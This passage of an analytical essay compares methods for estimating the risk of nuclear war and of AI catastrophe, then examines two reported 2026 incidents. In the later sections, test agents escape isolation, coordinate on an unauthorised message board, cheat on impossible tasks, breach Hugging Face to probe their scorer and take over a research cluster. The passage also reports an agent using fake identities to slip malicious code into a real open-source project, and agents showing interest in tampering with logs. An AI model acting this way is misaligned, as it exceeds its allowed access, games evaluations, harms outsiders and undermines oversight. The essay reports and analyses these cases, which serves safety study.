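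Lundgren weighted mishaps by risk, giving five units to a false warning of a missile attack, one to any other mishap during a crisis, and half a unit to any other mishap in calm times. His list came to 100 units. He counted one case in which one side had mistaken a mishap for enemy action: the alarm that Stanislav Petrov reported as false in 1983. He reasoned that the Soviet command had made a mistake by relying on faulty equipment and procedures, and that Petrov had departed from those procedures. Counting this one mistake, he estimated a 35 per cent chance that mishaps would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War.

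Leaving out Petrov's alarm lowers the estimate from 35 per cent to 15, so more than half of it depends on how to classify one night on which the officer on duty judged correctly. Leaving out Able Archer lowers it only to 33 per cent. Lundgren had counted that exercise as three false warnings that nobody acted on, so removing it reduces the number of mishaps but raises the estimated danger of each.

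Lundgren estimated that crises and mishaps together created a 44 per cent chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War. He then added the chance that a conventional war would turn nuclear. From 1495 to 1945 there were nine general wars involving most of the great powers. He assumed that nuclear weapons had prevented an unknown share of such wars after 1945, and that any that did occur would have had a 65 per cent chance of turning nuclear. Once he also allowed the number of crises and mishaps to vary by chance, the total probability of nuclear war reached 61 per cent, or 2.1 per cent a year.

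The Cold War did not end in nuclear war, so the 61 per cent is an estimate of how often a Cold War like that one would have, if his assumptions are right. The figure fell to 16 per cent when he halved or doubled all ten main assumptions in the optimistic direction, and rose to 95 per cent when he did the same in the pessimistic direction. This range shows that the record alone has not settled how likely nuclear war was, though he rightly argues that it doesn't entitle people to pick whichever number they like.

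### What the surveys asked

Other estimates come from surveys. Luisa Rodriguez collected several in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019). The oldest is US Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of experts. A 2008 survey covered global catastrophic risks, and in 2015 the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21) surveyed 50 national security experts. In 2018 the company Good Judgment asked its "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The table gives each result as a yearly probability.

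| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | A nuclear attack anywhere, within ten years | 2.2% |
| Catastrophic risk survey, 2008 | A nuclear war that kills at least a million people, by 2100 | 0.39% |
| The same survey | A nuclear war that kills at least a billion people, by 2100 | 0.12% |
| PS21, 2015 | A nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, within 20 years | 0.24% |
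| Good Judgment, 2018 | A nuclear attack by a state that kills anyone, before 2021 | 0.40% |
| Good Judgment, 2018 | The same, with at least one death in Russia | 0.01% |

These events are too different to compare directly. Lugar's figure is the highest partly because it covers terrorism. According to Barrett and colleagues, 79 per cent of his respondents thought that terrorists would be the ones to carry out a nuclear attack. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. These are equivalent to roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

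Rodriguez's best-known result is a 0.38 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. She averaged estimates of 0.9 per cent from Barrett and colleagues (counting only wars begun by mistake), 0.24 per cent from PS21 and 0.01 per cent from Good Judgment. Her figure for nuclear war between any countries is 1.1 per cent. Rethink Priorities warns that both figures look more precise than they are.

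The method of averaging matters as much as the inputs. A simple average is mostly determined by the largest number. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, gives the small ones equal influence:

(0.9 × 0.24 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.13 per cent

This is a third of Rodriguez's figure. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean because it has worked better for combining forecasts of the same event. But these three numbers refer to different events, so neither average is clearly the right one.

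### A forecast for London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a forecasting group called Samotsvety estimated the risk that someone staying in London would die in a nuclear attack within a month. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, published a critique with his own estimates.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| A NATO–Russia nuclear exchange kills someone within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
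| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed person has not managed to leave | 25% | 70% |
| If so, that person dies | 78% | 78% |
| All four | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's total is 15 times as high as Samotsvety's, but they nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear exchange. Scoblic based his figure for an exchange on a 5 per cent chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year and a 25 per cent chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Most of the gap between the totals comes from different views of what would happen next. Samotsvety thought that the two sides would probably stop before striking London and that attentive people would have time to leave. Scoblic replied that strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it begins. London's government and command centres would also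 make it a target.

Scoblic thought that, with so little evidence, 50 per cent would be a reasonable starting point for the probability of an attack on London. Two of the forecasters answered that ignorance doesn't imply 50 per cent. If a nuclear exchange could end in four ways (as a single accident, within Ukraine, within Europe, or in wider escalation), someone who knew nothing else would give each 25 per cent. Scoblic replied that someone could equally list five kinds of containment and make escalation look very unlikely. He is right that the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, but his 50 per cent has the same problem.

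The forecasters also thought that Scoblic had started too high by adjusting Rodriguez's 0.38 per cent upwards, when the geometric mean would have given him 0.13 per cent. They found it reassuring that these corrections would bring his total close to theirs, but the reassurance is weak because their largest disagreement with him, over whether escalation would reach London, remained.

### Can anyone referee these estimates?

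Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary from October 2022, argues that putting a number on that likelihood is a mistake. It agrees with Pavel Podvig that nuclear war is too rare for anyone to calculate its frequency. Subjective estimates are no better, because there is no way to decide between them, as Kennedy's and Bundy's figures show. Even teams of superforecasters rely on knowing how often an event usually happens. The nuclear specialist James Acton, whom Scoblic quotes, favours probabilistic forecasting in general but finds nuclear use "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude".

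Events also rarely show which estimate is more accurate. Samotsvety put the chance of a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a year at 0.8 per cent, and Scoblic put it at 1.25 per cent. A year without an exchange is only 1.005 times as likely under Samotsvety's estimate as under Scoblic's, so it would take centuries without one to tell which was closer.

The Brookings commentary also describes a bias in how people adjust their estimates. Russian leaders gain leverage by making public threats, and each threat pushes the estimates up, even if it only repeats the last one. Efforts to calm a crisis often happen in private, so they don't bring the estimates back down. The commentary recommends working out the paths to nuclear use and making each less attractive, instead of estimating probabilities.

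Seth Baum replies that Bayesian estimates don't need a long record of wars, because people can state a belief and revise it as evidence arrives. This answers Podvig but not the complaint that two people can revise carefully and still disagree. A better answer is that some parts of an estimate can be checked. Forecasters could test their predictions of how often NATO and Russian troops clash or how often warning systems give false alarms. Scoblic's first step, conventional war, also has a history of narrow escapes, but no such record exists for the final steps.

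Brookings would let an analyst call nuclear war "very" likely, or more likely than yesterday, but not put a number on it. A government choosing between moving its submarines and building more shelters still needs some idea of how much each would help. Hellman adds that crude figures can be enough. A risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable, while at 1 per cent a year a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war. Such figures help only if researchers can get within a factor of ten or so, and Acton doubts they can. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of the main methods for analysing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.

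Agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share inputs. Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman. Rodriguez included Barrett's result in her average, and Samotsvety and Scoblic both started from hers. A mistake in the number of crises would therefore affect all of them, much as the exercise tape in 1979 misled several command posts at once. A yearly risk of around 1 per cent is also about what 1/T gives without counting any near misses.

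### Whether the Cold War record still applies

Most of the incidents in these models are decades old, and one commenter on Turchin's post doubted that statistics from the 1950s mean much now. Barrett and colleagues assumed that false alarms still happen as often as they did from 1977 to 1983. Wildeford thinks the risk has fallen. He found no incident after 1995, credits better technology with reducing false alarms, and notes that the world's nuclear stockpile has dropped from over 63,000 weapons to under 14,000.

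Secrecy may explain some of the apparent drop in close calls since 1995. A commenter on Wildeford's list pointed out that six of its ten incidents were mainly American, three were Soviet or Russian, one involved both, and none came from the other seven nuclear states. Another commenter argued that newer warning networks have more parts that can fail, and that China's move towards launching on warning adds a third country that could react to a false alarm.

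Scoblic thought relations between the United States and Russia had become less stable even before 2022. Most of their arms control treaties had collapsed, and both countries were developing smaller nuclear weapons that leaders might be more willing to use. The forecasters answered that the two countries had renewed New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. But the extension ran only until February 2026.

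A model that separates r from p can account for such changes, since analysts can replace one number and keep the rest. Lundgren did this for different periods of the Cold War. He estimated that the Cuban crisis carried a 14 per cent risk of nuclear war, but that the same crisis after about 1976, when he thought both sides were under pressure to launch on warning, would have carried a 37 per cent risk. Analysts therefore can't apply a single Cold War rate to later periods. The higher figure is also less certain, because by his count no major crisis occurred in those later years to test it.

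## AI incidents and the argument about luck

People who study the risk from advanced AI have no record like the eight decades without nuclear war that forecasters of such a war can argue over, so they argue about how anyone would avoid a catastrophe at all. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that luck could be enough. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 per cent even if the field that studies the danger stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He called this "success without dignity", in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that humanity could hope for little more than to die with dignity.

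Much depends on how hard alignment is, that is, making AI systems pursue what people intend. Karnofsky thought danger was likely by default but not certain, and that fairly simple measures might contain it, such as training some AI systems to find dangers in others or having developers attack their own systems to expose weaknesses. If safe systems then greatly outnumbered unsafe ones, people could use them to keep the rest in check. He expected the effort to look terrible up close even if it succeeded, as he thinks most successful ventures do, including the avoidance of nuclear attacks since 1945.

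Karnofsky also thought that critics bear the burden of proof, because a takeover is a specific event and nobody has shown that it is certain. That is a good reason to put the chance of escape above zero, but it doesn't support any particular figure. One critic replied that the inventors of revolutionary technologies have seldom shown much foresight, citing social media companies. The critic also disputed the idea that things go well unless a catastrophe intervenes. If people have never really controlled technological progress, a good future would need a large improvement, which is unlikely to happen by luck.

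If developers aligned an AI system by luck, we would learn more about how hard alignment is than about how good their methods were. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and careless methods work 90 per cent of the time if it is easy and 5 per cent of the time if it is hard. If developers use careless methods and succeed, the probability that alignment is easy should rise from 50 to about 95 per cent, because success is 18 times as likely if alignment is easy. But their success wouldn't justify carelessness, because careful methods would have been at least as likely to work. If the next generation of systems turned out to be hard to align, the same careless methods would fail 95 per cent of the time.

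*Playing in the dark*, an essay on AI safety work, similarly argues that apparent success is weak evidence of skill among the people doing that work, because nobody can reliably measure progress towards the goal. It compares them to the "Whiz Kids", the American defence analysts of the Vietnam War, whose statistics improved while their side lost.

### Six conditions or many routes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each of six conditions a probability, assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the six together.

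| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI that plans and acts for itself | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
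| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, puts the chance of ruin at over 90 per cent and thinks Carlsmith's argument is structured backwards. In his view, most possible futures end in ruin, and people can avoid it only if many things go right.

The choice of whether to write ruin or safety as a chain of steps can alone produce most of the disagreement. Six steps at 60 per cent each multiply to about 5 per cent, so either outcome looks unlikely when written as such a chain. Anyone prone to the multiple-stage fallacy will therefore underestimate whichever outcome they have written this way. Carlsmith and Soares could test their figures by estimating the probability of ruin with one chain and of safety with another, then checking whether the two add up to 100 per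 cent.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each route to ruin gives the overall chance of avoiding ruin only if the routes are independent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate four kinds of route: misaligned systems acting on their own, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that rushes systems into use. They argue that blocking one route reduces only the risk from that route, and that an analyst must look for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before drawing conclusions about the total risk.

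Suppose people have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of the four routes. If the routes were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Now suppose one regulator oversees all four and has an 80 per cent chance of being competent. If it is competent, people avoid each route 95 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, they avoid each only 20 per cent of the time. The chance of avoiding any single route is still 80 per cent, but the chance of avoiding all four rises to 65 per cent.

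Along one route, a shared weakness raises the risk instead, as the staff shortage did in the hospital example, where four people checked a dose. Sienicki and Sienicki note that prevention and recovery may well share institutions and infrastructure. They give no probability of extinction, and they say that evidence for one step of a route is not evidence for the whole route.

### The breach of Hugging Face

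Two incidents in July 2026 are evidence about the early steps. Both were precursors in the engineers' sense, because each completed part of a path to something worse, but neither was a narrowly averted existential catastrophe.

The first incident began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents bypassed both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

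OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that scorer. According to OpenAI, the scorer in use did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their results.

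The isolation failed, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it puts on its public products. It had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. Staff also missed chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet use in late May. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July OpenAI repaired the affected service and wiped the message board without realising its importance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day.

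No single safeguard ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues think activity dropped from 12 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator they identified, and because the break-in had turned up nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face itself found the intrusion, replaced some of the stolen credentials and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after agents had turned back to its internal systems, where they gained full control of a research cluster. The next day OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face breach and shut the tests down.

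OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against an unexpected one.

The outside investigation has limits too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to cover how well the safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators were free to say whether anything important was missing. To get through the transcripts in six days, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that the model lied to them but could not rule out that it had.

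### The code that a maintainer refused

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had agents attack a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this time they didn't have to break out, and it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI ran the test 122 times across several models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

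In the worst incident, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using false identities to vouch for its own work. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a bystander read the code and publicly warned that it was harmful, and that the project's maintainer then rejected it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

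The agent chose its target because it mistook two unconnected developers for part of the exercise, and its plan for using the code to win would not have worked. But the code could still have infected the computers of people who worked on the project or installed its software. A different decision by the maintainer would alone have turned the failed test into a real attack on strangers.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but warned against treating them as separate breaches, since most came from a few connected chains of behaviour. A count of affected runs is more useful. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its model went beyond the test's limits and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. This measures r directly, though only for this model in this test.

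Far less is known about p. Maintainers review proposed changes partly to keep out bad code, so the project had a barrier designed to stop such attempts. The Hacker News credits the person who spoke up but does not estimate how often someone would do so. A single refusal would be unsurprising even if reviewers missed half of all such attempts.

### Warnings or faulty tests

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its technical report is calmer and describes misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents to coincide. That coincidence looks less rare given that agents had first set up a message board in May, during training on other tasks, and did so again within days of losing it. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training that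 led to the main model involved.

In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, sees the breach as a warning about cooperation among AI systems. He was struck that agents pooled their work and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks for the group, and he fears that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, who wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

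Cotra's figure measures distance, not probability. She was comparing the breach with the simple cheating by single agents that developers had reported six months earlier. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. She thought a takeover could plausibly follow if later models joined in and the company handed over more of its work. Each of those steps needs its own evidence. The July incidents did not get as far as Sienicki and Sienicki's account requires for an existential catastrophe, in which effects in the real world spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop them and prevent recovery.

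Others emphasise how narrow the agents' aims were. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The agents' narrow aims are a good reason not to imagine hostile machines, but they offer little reassurance about harm, since the agents did real damage while pursuing a test score.

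The best argument for treating the events as faulty tests is that the testers had removed barriers on purpose. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. Some readers of the OpenAI reports asked why the company had not used isolated machines. When OpenAI later reran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often the public versions would attack infrastructure.

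These incidents are better evidence about the organisations involved. The people who left out the monitoring and let the tests continue were not part of the experiment, and they or others could make the same mistakes in other work. Some critics had accused AI companies of exaggerating such dangers to impress people. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* notes that this charge is harder to make against AISI, because it has no model to sell.

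### Repairs and their limits

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning during any training or testing with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. The company has also tightened isolation and is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer control over network access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts.

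These measures address both r and p, since better training should make attempts rarer and monitoring should catch more of them. They also go further than the early July repairs, which closed particular gaps and held for only a few days. OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable and that controls must be independent of one another.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, doubts that such lessons will be enough. It argues that nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of an AI's mind, because developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them part by part. The July investigations are a partial counterexample, because researchers could reconstruct much of why agents joined the attack from the agents' written reasoning. But that evidence might not be available next time. Wijk and colleagues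 found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, though not the record of their reasoning. Cotra warns that future groups of agents could hide their actions better, and is not sure there will be another warning as clear as this one.
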